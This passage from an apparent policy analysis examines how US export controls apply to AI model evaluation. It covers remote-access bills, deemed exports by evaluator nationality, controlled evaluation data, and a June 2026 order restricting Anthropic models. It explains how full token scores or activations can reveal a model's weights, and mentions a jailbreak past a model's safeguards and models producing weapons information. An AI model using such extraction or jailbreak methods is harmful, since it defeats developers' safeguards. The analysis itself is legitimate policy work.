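The US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would amend ECRA so that Commerce could control remote access to any item under US jurisdiction, not only chips, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to determine that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Penalties could apply both to those who use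 an item without permission and to those who provide the access.

The bill would leave any license requirement to Commerce, which would have to keep the relevant committees of Congress informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval. If Commerce then restricted a hosted model, it would no longer have to show that answering a prompt releases the model's technology.

During the debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner said the definition covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The bill that passed refers only to "a foreign person", so it would let Commerce restrict UK AISI. It contains no exemption for allied governments or safety testing. It could also apply to a foreign employee in New York who uses a server in Virginia.

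The Senate has not passed the bill. It was still before the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. Senator David McCormick introduced a companion bill in December 2025, and it went to the same committee, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*.

Two weeks after the Anthropic order, two other members of the House still described remote use as a gap in export controls. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that their Cloud Security Act, which is also about renting chips, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

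### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

BIS issued a rule on rented chips in November 2026 without waiting for the Senate to act on the bill. The rule and the bill are easy to confuse because both concern "remote access". The rule requires a license to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if the shipper knows they will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. It also applies if the company's parent is headquartered in one of those places.

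In this design, the export is the shipment of the chips, and the remote customers are a reason to require a license for it, so BIS did not have to decide whether using a chip over the internet is an export. The design fits existing data centers less neatly, since those already serving such customers must obtain a license within 90 days to continue or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements open to dispute.

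The rule controls hardware and who may rent large amounts of it. It does not treat a model's answers as exports, so it does not restrict an evaluator in London who uses a model hosted in California.

### From chat to weights

"Hosted access" covers several kinds of testing, and the argument that it isn't an export gets weaker as evaluators see more of the model's inner workings. The table applies BIS's test to an evaluator in London. BIS has not ruled on most of these cases.

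| Access | What the evaluator receives | Is it an export of the model or its technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Answers | No, on BIS's published reasoning |
| Safeguards off | Answers, including dangerous ones | No, though some answers may be controlled themselves |
| Token probabilities | Scores for possible next tokens | Probably not for a few scores; open to dispute for complete sets in bulk |
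| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Answers from a retrained copy | No, unless the developer also shares non-public know-how |
| Internal activations | Numbers from inside the network | Disputed, and more likely the more complete they are |
| Source code | The developer's code | Yes |
| Weights on the evaluator's machines | The model | Yes |

Switching off the safeguards changes what the model will write but reveals nothing new about how it works. Fine-tuning is similar as long as the retrained weights stay on the developer's servers. The evaluator sends in examples, the developer's system adjusts a copy of the model, and the evaluator queries that copy. If the developer's engineers explain unpublished training methods during this process, the explanation may itself count as technology under the export rules.

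Token probabilities are the scores a model gives to each possible next token before it picks one. They reveal a little about the model's structure. In a typical language model, the last step multiplies a list of d internal numbers, h, by a matrix W to produce a score for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × h

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and d, the width of the network, is 8,000. Each full set of scores contains 100,000 numbers, but after about 8,000 varied prompts every new set is a combination of earlier ones. An evaluator who collects enough complete sets can work out d. The sets also determine W, except for an unknown change of coordinates. A developer that shows only the top few scores reveals much less. Commerce could argue that complete scores reveal part of the design, while the developer could answer that the width of one layer is hardly "necessary" for building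 the model.

Internal activations are the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it works. Evaluators may want them in order to see whether a model's reasoning matches what it writes. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights to give an output y:

y = W × x

If x has 10,000 numbers, 10,000 independent pairs of x and y are enough to calculate every weight in that layer. Real networks have more complicated steps between observable points, and a developer may expose only a few of those points. But an evaluator with complete activations might have the weights in another form, in which case the developer could no longer call the access only potential.

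The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered a rough guide in 2016, when it discussed which descriptions of a system fall outside the EAR. It said it could judge fairly reliably whether technology is subject to the EAR by asking whether the owner would readily share it with competitors. Few developers would share full activations with a competitor. A developer that wants to avoid the dispute could run the evaluator's analysis on its own servers and return only the result, such as a score for how strongly the model represents a particular idea.

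There is no such dispute about source code, because the definition of "release" explicitly covers it. An evaluator who reads unpublished source code on a shared screen has received it, just as if they had downloaded the file.

Sending the weights to London is also plainly an export, whether they count as technology or software, because an item has left the country. The classification matters if the institute instead puts the weights on machines it rents in the United States. Nothing then leaves the country, so whether there is an export depends on the deemed export rule. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology. If the weights are instead compiled software, the exclusion for object code would apply, and a foreign evaluator could hold a complete copy in Virginia without a deemed export.

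## Deemed exports and the nationality of evaluators

Under the deemed export rule, a developer that lets a foreign evaluator read its unpublished source code in Virginia needs a license if it would need one to send the same code to the evaluator's country.

Most closed model material is now EAR99, so an evaluator's nationality seldom creates a license requirement. Nationality matters when the control list covers the material, as it does some encryption source code, or when BIS restricts a company by letter.

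### Which country a person counts as

The EAR assign each foreign person a single country, that of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, consider an Indian national who becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom. Releases to this person count as exports to the United Kingdom, whether they happen in London, on a visit to Germany or in the United States. This remains true if the person later becomes British and keeps the Indian passport, because the British citizenship is more recent. If someone's status is uncertain, BIS looks at their family, professional, financial and employment ties.

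US permanent residents and refugees are not foreign persons, so a Chinese citizen with a green card may read code in California that a British official could see only with a license.

The State Department's weapons rules, ITAR, are stricter. Under *22 C.F.R. § 120.51*, a release abroad counts as a reexport to every country where the recipient has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. The same test applies inside the United States. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* guidance adds that the State Department also considers country of birth. The table compares only the written tests, so it omits country of birth.

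| Person | Country under the EAR | Countries under ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain | Britain | India and Britain |
| British citizen who used to be a Chinese citizen | Britain | Britain and China |
| British citizen who later became a permanent resident of Singapore | Singapore | Britain and Singapore |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | None | None |

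Commerce's inspector general recommended in 2004 that BIS use country of birth instead of citizenship or residency, fearing that the existing test could let people from countries of concern get controlled technology. BIS asked for comments in 2005 and received 311, almost all opposed. It announced in the Federal Register (2006) that it would keep the existing test, reasoning that people declare an affiliation through citizenship or residency but do not choose where they are born.

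### Foreign staff inside an American developer

A developer that wants to show listed technology to a researcher on a work visa may have to apply for a license for that one person. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) ask for a passport, a visa and a résumé that explains every gap and lists any military service. They also ask for place of birth, which does not determine whether a license is needed but may affect how BIS judges the risk. BIS's policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the license conditions, which usually include a yearly report on the person's job and immigration status.

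BIS has often exempted foreign staff from its newer controls. Since October 2022, a Chinese engineer in California has been able to learn listed technology for advanced chips without a license, although sending the same technology to Shanghai would require one. BIS was stricter in its September 2024 controls on quantum computing and a new transistor design. Most foreign staff need no license under these controls, but nationals of China, Russia and other countries of concern generally do, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. BIS mostly exempted people who already had their jobs when the controls began.

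In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy at the State Department and the White House, explained the general practice by saying that the Biden administration had worried about the effect on American business. The control on model weights contained a similar exemption for permanent staff. The June 2026 order had no such exemption and barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models.

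### Officials on secondment and visitors

A diplomatic or official passport does not exempt its holder from the deemed export rule. BIS's FAQs list diplomats and military personnel among the people the rule covers, along with students, tourists and business visitors.

A developer may give controlled technology to CAISI without making an export, because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not treat a transfer within the United States as an export unless the recipient is a foreign person. But if a British official on secondment to CAISI then opens the file, the technology has been released to a foreign person. Working for a US agency does not change the official's nationality, so someone must check whether the material needs a license for export to Britain and whether an exception applies.

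The official's employer may matter too. BIS's FAQs discuss an Indian national on sabbatical from an organization on the Entity List of restricted parties. Because the organization still employs him, BIS treats a release to him as a release to it. By the same reasoning, sharing technology with an official whom UK AISI still employs could count as sharing it with the institute, and rules on foreign government users could then apply. This is only an analogy, since the FAQ concerns a restricted organization, not an allied government.

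Short visits can also involve deemed exports. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists site visits, demonstrations and oral briefings among the ways they can occur. BIS can license a single tour, and may then waive the yearly report. A host can avoid a deemed export by keeping controlled technology out of the briefing and off the screens.

The deemed export rule does not normally cover compiled programs, but transferring some encryption software within the United States to a foreign embassy or affiliate is an export even if the software is compiled.

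### Third-country nationals at a foreign evaluator

If a British institute lawfully receives controlled source code and shows it to an Indian employee who is not a permanent resident of Britain, that is a deemed reexport to India. According to BIS's *Deemed Reexport Guidance*, the agency published guidance in 2013 on when such releases need no further permission, and in 2016 turned it into section 734.20 of the EAR.

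The institute must first be authorized to receive the code itself. BIS's *Activities that are not deemed reexports* then gives it three ways to share the code with a foreign colleague:

- **By destination.** The institute knows that the code could go from the United States to the colleague's country without a license or under a license exception.
- **By nationality.** The colleague is a permanent and regular employee and a national only of countries in Country Group A:5, a list of close US partners. The release must take place in one of those countries or in the United States.
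- **By clearance or screening.** This covers permanent and regular employees of other nationalities. The institute must have effective procedures against diversion, and the release must take place in a country where it is located or operates, or in the United States. The employee needs a security clearance from the institute's own government, or the institute must screen them and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement. British, Canadian, Australian and Dutch bodies can instead rely on certain arrangements they already use under ITAR.

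A "permanent and regular" employee has a job lasting at least a year, or is a long-term contractor who works full time and only for the institute, under its direction.

Screening checks for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Such contacts include regular travel to those countries, business relationships, a home or income there, and continuing contact with their nationals. Nationality alone does not bar anyone, but BIS presumes that a person with such contacts poses a risk. Read literally, the definition could cover an employee who regularly phones their parents in Shanghai. The institute must keep its screening records for at least five years and show them to BIS for law enforcement purposes. A government institute whose staff already hold clearances would do better to rely on those than on screening.

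Section 734.20 probably covers UK AISI. It refers to an "entity" and does not mention governments, but it includes places where the entity "conducts official business", a phrase that the matching ITAR rule uses for government bodies and international organizations.

### A mixed team in London

Suppose BIS licenses a developer to send a British institute source code that requires an export license for every country, and the license adds no conditions about staff. Three of the institute's permanent employees want to read the code in London: a lifelong British citizen, an Indian national on a work visa, and a naturalized Briton who was born in China and used to be a Chinese citizen.

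Under the EAR, all three may read it. The license for Britain covers both the lifelong British citizen and the naturalized colleague, whose most recent citizenship is British. The release to the colleague is therefore not a deemed reexport, and the institute does not have to screen for it.

The Indian colleague cannot use the destination route, because they count as Indian and the code needs a license for India. But India has been in Country Group A:5 since 2018, so the colleague may read the code under the nationality route if they hold no nationality from outside the group. If they were a permanent resident of Britain, they would not need section 734.20.

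If the colleague were a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the institute would have to use the clearance or screening route.

If the Indian colleague traveled to California and the developer's engineers showed them the code there, the developer would be making a deemed export to India. Section 734.20 would not help, because it covers only releases by entities outside the United States. The developer would need a license or an exception, even though the colleague had already read the code in London.

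If the code is technical data under ITAR and the State Department has authorized the institute to hold it, the lifelong British citizen may still read it. Leaving aside a broader exemption for Britain and Australia, whether the others may read it depends on eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*.

ITAR's nationality exemption covers people who are nationals only of NATO or EU members, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland, so the Indian colleague does not qualify. A second exemption allows access after a security clearance or screening, but only where domestic law prevents the employer from using the nationality exemption, as British discrimination law might. Britain and the United States have exchanged diplomatic notes on using the ITAR rule, which suggests that British bodies can rely on it in practice. If the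 institute could not, it would need separate permission.

The naturalized colleague's case is less clear. Because they once held Chinese citizenship, under ITAR the release counts as a reexport to China as well as a release in Britain. Yet they are now a national only of Britain, so on a plain reading they qualify for the nationality exemption after signing a non-disclosure agreement. The State Department also considers country of birth, however, so a cautious lawyer would prefer to rely on a security clearance.

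### Records, separate access and discrimination law

To apply these rules, an employer has to know the latest citizenship or permanent residency of everyone who could see controlled material. For ITAR, it also has to know their past citizenships. It then has to restrict access accordingly, for example by limiting who can open a code repository or join a meeting about the code.

BIS expects applicants for deemed export licenses to describe these measures in a technology control plan. Its FAQs list six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

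AI tools make separation harder because people can reach a model indirectly, which a check of who has an account with the developer would miss. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to trace internal tools and automated agents that might pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

When US employers comply with deemed export rules, the Immigration and Nationality Act still generally bars them from basing hiring or firing decisions on citizenship, immigration status or national origin. The Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) reports that some employers broke this law because they misunderstood export controls.

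Hiring only US citizens is the clearest mistake, because permanent residents, refugees and asylees may receive controlled technology on the same terms as citizens. The EAR define the protected persons they exempt by citing the law against citizenship discrimination. According to the National Law Review, General Motors required permanent residents to show foreign passports as a condition of employment and agreed in a settlement to stop. An employer can still ask about nationality to decide who needs an export license, but should keep that process separate from checking whether someone may work in the United States.

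Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011) explains that the State Department created the clearance and screening exemption partly because collecting staff nationalities and birthplaces conflicted with human rights, privacy and labor laws in foreign employers' own countries.

### Should the law follow people?

BIS defends the deemed export rule by arguing that working side by side in a laboratory or on a factory floor is the most effective way to disclose sensitive know-how. A control that covered only shipments and files would not apply to a foreign engineer who learned a design in California and rebuilt it in their own country.

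In *Management Alert*, Scott (2023), writing as Commerce's assistant inspector general, criticized the exemption for chip technology and warned that Chinese nationals could learn technology in the United States that American companies may not send to China without a license. BIS was relying partly on companies to protect the technology without checking whether their procedures worked. BIS and the other agencies involved had concluded that requiring licenses could harm American innovation, an effect ECRA requires them to consider. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to guard their secrets. The alert identifies a plausible risk but doesn't report an actual leak.

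Critics of the rule say it keeps out people whose skills a team needs. In their 2005 comments, universities and companies warned that tighter rules would make foreign researchers feel unwelcome, and argued that the government already screened these researchers for visas. Visa screening is only a partial answer, because the officer who admits someone does not decide which technologies they should see. BIS can also point to its policy of approving license applications that pose no unacceptable risk, but a key specialist who has to wait for a license may still miss a test that must finish before a model's release.

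The rule also works poorly for international teams. A British institute authorized to hold controlled code can show it to a Chinese employee with a British security clearance without further permission from BIS. An American developer may need a license to show the same code to a Chinese employee doing the same job. The British government's vetting of its employee explains the difference, but American companies have no equivalent way to replace a license with vetting.

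Abolishing the rule would probably take a decision by BIS or Congress. Some commenters in 2005 questioned whether the rule was constitutional, but according to the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order, Congress appears to have accepted BIS's authority over deemed exports. Foreign government evaluators can often work under the rule, because section 734.20 accepts a clearance from any host government. An institute outside the group of close US partners may find it harder to get permission to receive the code at all.

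## Evaluation data as controlled technical information

The EAR classify information by what it would help someone make or do, so a test result can need a license even when the model that produced it does not. A developer can currently send closed weights to Britain without a license in ordinary cases, as EAR99, but might need one to send a transcript of the same model explaining how to produce a listed pathogen. The British institute could use the weights to generate a similar transcript, but no entry on the control list currently covers weights because of the answers they might produce.

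### The questions to ask of each document

A developer can first check whether the material is public. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* counts a computer-readable dataset as published once its author submits it to journal reviewers, or to researchers doing fundamental research, intending it to become public if accepted. Some question sets therefore qualify before they appear, but not those that their authors plan to keep private so that developers cannot train models on the answers.

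The exclusion for fundamental research does not cover confidential material that a developer supplies for the research. UK AISI's plan to publish a paper would not by itself allow a developer to send the institute a controlled transcript.

If the material is not public, the developer must determine whether it is technology for a listed item. *Technology Definitions*, published by the Pentagon's export control agency (DTSA), reproduces the EAR definition of technology, which expressly includes tables and formulae. A general note to the control list limits most entries to information specifically responsible for the item's controlled features, a test that ordinary laboratory skills seldom meet.

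Developers need to check ITAR and the nuclear rules separately from the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that items exclusively controlled by ITAR are outside the EAR. BIS can decide whether a document is subject to the EAR, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), that decision does not affect other agencies' rules. A developer that is unsure whether ITAR applies can ask the State Department for a formal ruling.

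The table applies these questions to the material that evaluators and developers exchange.

| Material | Published or fundamental research? | Technology for a listed item? | ITAR or nuclear rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall scores | Often | Almost never | Only in unusual cases, such as a classified test |
| Test methods | Often | Seldom | Seldom |
| Question sets | Public benchmarks yes, private sets no | Seldom, unless a question contains controlled detail | Possible for weapons questions |
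| Full transcripts | Seldom | Depends on the model's answers | Possible for weapons tasks |
| New software flaws | Not until someone makes them public | Possible for an explanation of how to exploit the flaw | Possible for military hacking tools |
| Expert annotations on weapons tasks | Seldom | Often possible | Often possible |

Annotations can be more sensitive than the transcript they describe. A model's answer may mix correct and incorrect steps that an untrained reader cannot tell apart. A specialist who marks the correct steps and fixes the others turns the answer into usable instructions.

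### Biological and chemical technology

Most of the relevant entries for biological and chemical tests cover technology for making listed materials or equipment. The last column reflects only the controls on chemical and biological weapons and does not account for license exceptions.

| Technology entry | What the technology is for | License for Britain? |
|---|---|---|
| 1E001 | Developing or producing listed pathogens and toxins (1C351), genetic elements and modified organisms (1C353) or plant pathogens (1C354) | Yes |
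| 1E351 | Disposing of those biological agents | Yes |
| 1E001 | Developing or producing listed precursor chemicals (1C350) | No |
| 1E350 | Facilities for making those chemicals | No |
| 2E001, 2E002 and 2E301 | Developing, producing or using listed chemical and biological equipment (2B350 and 2B352) | No |

BIS requires a license to send the pathogen technology to any country, including Canada. For the chemical and equipment entries, it exempts members of the Australia Group, whose governments have agreed on common controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. BIS's *Part 772* lists Britain, Japan and South Korea as members, but not Singapore or Kenya. A developer could therefore send some chemical technology to UK AISI without a license, but would need one to send it to Singapore's institute.

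### Intrusion software

In the EAR, "intrusion software" means software that evades monitoring or defeats a device's protections in order to take or change data, or to run someone else's instructions. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) explain that the control does not cover exploits themselves, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. Even an unpublished, working exploit is normally EAR99. The control covers these related items:

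- systems and software specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software (ECCNs 4A005 and 4D004);
- technology for developing, producing or using those systems and that software (4E001.a);
- technology for developing intrusion software (4E001.c).

A developer may therefore be able to send a finished exploit to London more easily than an explanation of how to write one. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers about cyberattack tools could be controlled technology, but many answers about hacking would not qualify because they would not help anyone develop intrusion software or the tools that control it.

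These entries require a license for every country except Canada unless an exception applies, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. The controls come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use items. When BIS proposed adopting them in 2015, it received almost 300 comments, many from people worried about security research, according to its Federal Register notice. The United States went back to its partners instead of amending the proposal, and in December 2017 the group agreed to exclude technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

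Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analyzing it with them, so that it can be resolved. Cyber incident response means giving such people the information they need to deal with an attack. Technology shared for either purpose falls outside 4E001.a and 4E001.c and is likely to be EAR99. The entry, reproduced in Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2022), still allows governments to check whether a claim to the exclusion is genuine.

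These exclusions fit a software company or a national cyber agency better than a model-testing institute. If a developer tells Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) about a flaw so the agency can coordinate a fix, that is vulnerability disclosure. Sending the same information to UK AISI to assess the model's capabilities probably doesn't qualify, unless the institute is also helping to resolve the flaw.

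UK AISI could still benefit from License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which allows exports to government users outside Country Group D. That group contains countries that BIS treats as higher risks, including China, but not Britain. The exporter cannot use ACE if it knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item against a computer system without the owner's permission. An institute attacking its own test network has that permission, unlike an intelligence agency planning to break into a foreign network.

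### Weapons and nuclear information

ITAR controls "technical data", which is broadly the information required to design, make, operate or repair a weapon or other item on the US Munitions List. Category XIV of that list covers chemical and biological agents, including biological agents modified to be more effective weapons. Category XI, which covers military electronics, may include military hacking tools.

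Under ITAR, giving assistance can require permission, as sharing documents can. An American weapons specialist who helps a foreign institute work out how to make or use a listed weapon may be providing a "defense service", even if the specialist shares no files. Marking a model's answers could come close to providing such a service if the specialist explains what the model got wrong.

Part 810 applies to nuclear reactors, uranium enrichment, the reprocessing of spent fuel and related technology. The Energy Department gives general permission to share much of this technology with listed countries, including Britain, but requires specific permission for the most sensitive kinds, such as enrichment. Part 810 does not cover public information or the results of fundamental research.

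The Atomic Energy Act has a separate category called Restricted Data, which covers information about designing and manufacturing nuclear weapons, producing nuclear material for them and using such material to produce energy. It excludes information the government has declassified. The government has long maintained that information can fall into this category from the moment someone creates it, even if that person had no access to government secrets. Publication does not automatically remove the restriction. How this doctrine applies to a model's answer is unsettled, but on the government's view, a sufficiently detailed answer about weapon design could be Restricted Data as soon as the model produces it.

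Neither the EAR's exclusion for published information nor a Commerce license would permit a developer to give Restricted Data to a foreign institute. Britain and the United States exchange nuclear weapons information under a 1958 defense agreement, which works through the two governments. A developer testing a model on nuclear weapons would have to involve the Energy Department from the beginning.

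### When a model writes the controlled information

Like Rozenshtein, Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model's answer can be controlled technology, because the definitions refer to what information is for, not who wrote it. A missile schematic poses the same risk whether an engineer or a model drew it.

The article reports the Law Reform Institute's tests of publicly available models from four leading American developers. The researchers worked with an expert who had classified items for the State Department. They asked direct questions about several kinds of weapons on the US Munitions List and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category.

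These results make the legal problem hard to dismiss, but the researchers built no tool to check whether the answers were correct. Accuracy affects the law as well as the danger, because an incorrect instruction is unlikely to be necessary for making a weapon.

The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to determine and control the sending of an item abroad. For a closed model, Just Security concludes that the exporter is the company that developed the model and gave the user access. The company chooses its users and safeguards, and the foreign user is the recipient. Civil liability does not depend on intent, so a company would not automatically escape it if a user tricked the model.

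Developers can object that models learn largely from public text, so their answers mostly repeat what anyone could look up. Just Security gives three replies. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no source contains. ITAR recognizes only certain ways of making information public, so information posted on a web page may count as public under the EAR but not under ITAR. And a private answer to one user does not count as publication.

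A model does not publish information by giving it to a user in a private answer, but information already on an open website is published under the EAR however the user obtains it. It is harder to judge what a model adds when it combines sources. If it lists published steps in an order that the literature already gives, no new information has left the country, but if it supplies an unpublished adjustment that makes the steps work, that adjustment may be controlled.

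Telling these cases apart takes a specialist who knows the literature. Just Security estimates that classifying technical information typically takes hours of expert work. If an institute produced 5,000 transcripts and each took two hours to classify, the job would take 10,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for five specialists. Developers could reduce this by reviewing only transcripts on sensitive subjects, but they would have to trust their method for selecting them.

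The problem also exists inside the developer's own offices, because a controlled answer from an internal model to a foreign employee in California may be a deemed export. Internal models may be more capable than public ones and lack their safeguards. Just Security recommends logging the use of internal models and calls for State Department and BIS guidance focused on the most dangerous subjects.

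### A cyber test with an unpatched flaw

Suppose a developer in California tests an unreleased model on a cyber range, a simulated company network built for practice attacks. The model breaks in through a flaw in a commercial program that is also used outside the range. Nobody has told the program's maker about the flaw. UK AISI then asks for the complete transcript of the test.

Most of the file is likely to be routine commands, error messages and failed attempts, much of it based on public documentation. The exploit is normally EAR99. If the model also built a separate tool to deliver and control exploits, that tool could fall under 4D004. The most likely problem is the model's explanation of how it turned the flaw into a working attack, which is unpublished and may be technology for developing intrusion software under 4E001.c.

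What the developer may do then depends on the recipient and the purpose. The developer can send the explanation to the program's maker, even one in another country, as vulnerability disclosure. It can send the explanation to the NCSC on the same basis if the agency will help coordinate a fix. It would probably have to rely on ACE to send the material to UK AISI for an evaluation of the model, and ACE should be available if the institute uses the material only on its own systems. The developer could not ordinarily rely on ACE to send the material to an institute run by the Chinese government.

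ITAR would become a concern if the flaw were in a weapons system or the model had been developing a hacking tool for military use. Part 810 and the Restricted Data rules would not normally apply to an attack on an ordinary company network.

The classification can change when the maker fixes the flaw. If the maker publishes a full account, that information is no longer subject to the EAR. But public notices often omit the details an attacker would need, and those details remain subject to the EAR. The developer could send a shortened transcript immediately and the rest once the full account is public.

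### A biology test with an expert answer key

Suppose American specialists in biological weapons write a private test for a developer. The test measures whether a model can help someone overcome the practical difficulties of producing a dangerous pathogen. The answer key gives the correct response to each question, explains common mistakes and describes how an expert would recognize a good answer. A British institute asks for the whole test to check the developer's results.

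The specialists plan to keep the key secret, so the exclusions for published information and fundamental research do not cover it as a whole, though individual facts in it may still be public. If the key deals only with general laboratory practice, it is probably EAR99. If it contains unpublished information required for producing a listed pathogen, it falls under 1E001, and the developer needs a license to export it to Britain unless an exception applies.

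If the specialists used classified information from government work, the developer cannot treat the key as an ordinary commercial document. If the key explains how to make an agent more effective as a weapon, it may be technical data under ITAR. A similar test about nuclear weapons could contain Restricted Data.

The British institute could avoid part of this by writing its own answer key and keeping it in London. The developer's model would answer the questions, and the institute would grade the answers in London. But if the institute sent its key to California, the copy there would be subject to the EAR, like almost everything in the United States. Returning that copy to London could require a license, even though British specialists wrote it. The model's answers could also be controlled, whoever wrote the key.

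### Why a score is easier to share

In both examples, the developer could usually tell the British institute the overall score without an export license. "The model completed seven of ten attacks" does not explain how to carry out any of them, and "the model answered 80 percent of the biology questions correctly" does not include the questions or answers. Neither statement is necessary for developing, producing or using a listed item.

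A score reveals more as the developer adds detail. If a developer reports that a model can reliably break into a particular product, readers learn that the product has a flaw, though probably not how to exploit it. Results for individual questions show what the model knows, and explanations of those results may contain the controlled answers. A company may keep a score confidential for commercial reasons, and a government may classify a score from a secret test, but neither makes the score "technology" under the EAR.

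This arrangement is legally simple, but the institute gets a weaker check because it cannot tell from a score whether the model found a real flaw, exploited a mistake in the test or received help from the developer's staff.

### The December 2026 cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government before announcing them and were withholding their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

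*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private discussions began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and cybersecurity agency, that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

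On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Britain's NCSC confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He referred questions to the NSA about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

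Under US export controls, the companies might have needed a license or an exception to send their methods directly to Britain's NCSC. Technology for equipment that defeats encryption can fall under ECCN 5E002, which is separate from the intrusion-software entries and their exclusion for vulnerability disclosure. The US government could have sent the methods more easily, because a license exception covers exports made by its own agencies.

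There is no evidence that this explains the order of events. Neither the companies' statement nor the news reports mention export law, and the EAR do not generally require a company to report a discovery to the US government. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. The companies had also consulted the government on what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the difficulty of warning the public without causing panic or helping adversaries. Once the government had classified the details, its secrecy rules would in any case have limited what it could tell Britain and how.

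Anthropic had been more open about two earlier sets of findings. In July, it published improved attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). In late November, it published a theoretical attack on a newer kind of cryptography after showing the results to outside cryptographers and the US government. The December weaknesses affect algorithms already in use, which justifies greater secrecy whether or not a license was necessary.

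## The June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license for any foreign person to access two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement lasted 18 days and applied even to allied governments. Rozenshtein describes it as the first time the US government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

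### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and passed questions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to another model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend important software and networks. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that the program includes roughly 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

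UK AISI had helped prepare the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) names the institute among the testers who together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. The US government took part too. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

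Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of the safeguards. Reddie writes that the finding reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that the problem was narrow. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a source familiar with Anthropic as saying that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not heard about a national security threat before then.

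Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Until further notice, the company would need an individual license to export, reexport or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement also covered deemed exports, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a reprint of Bloomberg's report, has the longest published quotation from the letter.

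The published quotations from the letter mention exporting, transferring and releasing the models, but not using them online. Anthropic could perhaps have read the order as covering only the weights and kept its service running, but it would have risked prosecution if Commerce disagreed. Anthropic instead treated the order as a ban on all foreign access. Because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans who needed no license. Its other models stayed available.

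### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden tasks, and a narrow one for only a few. The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this one was.

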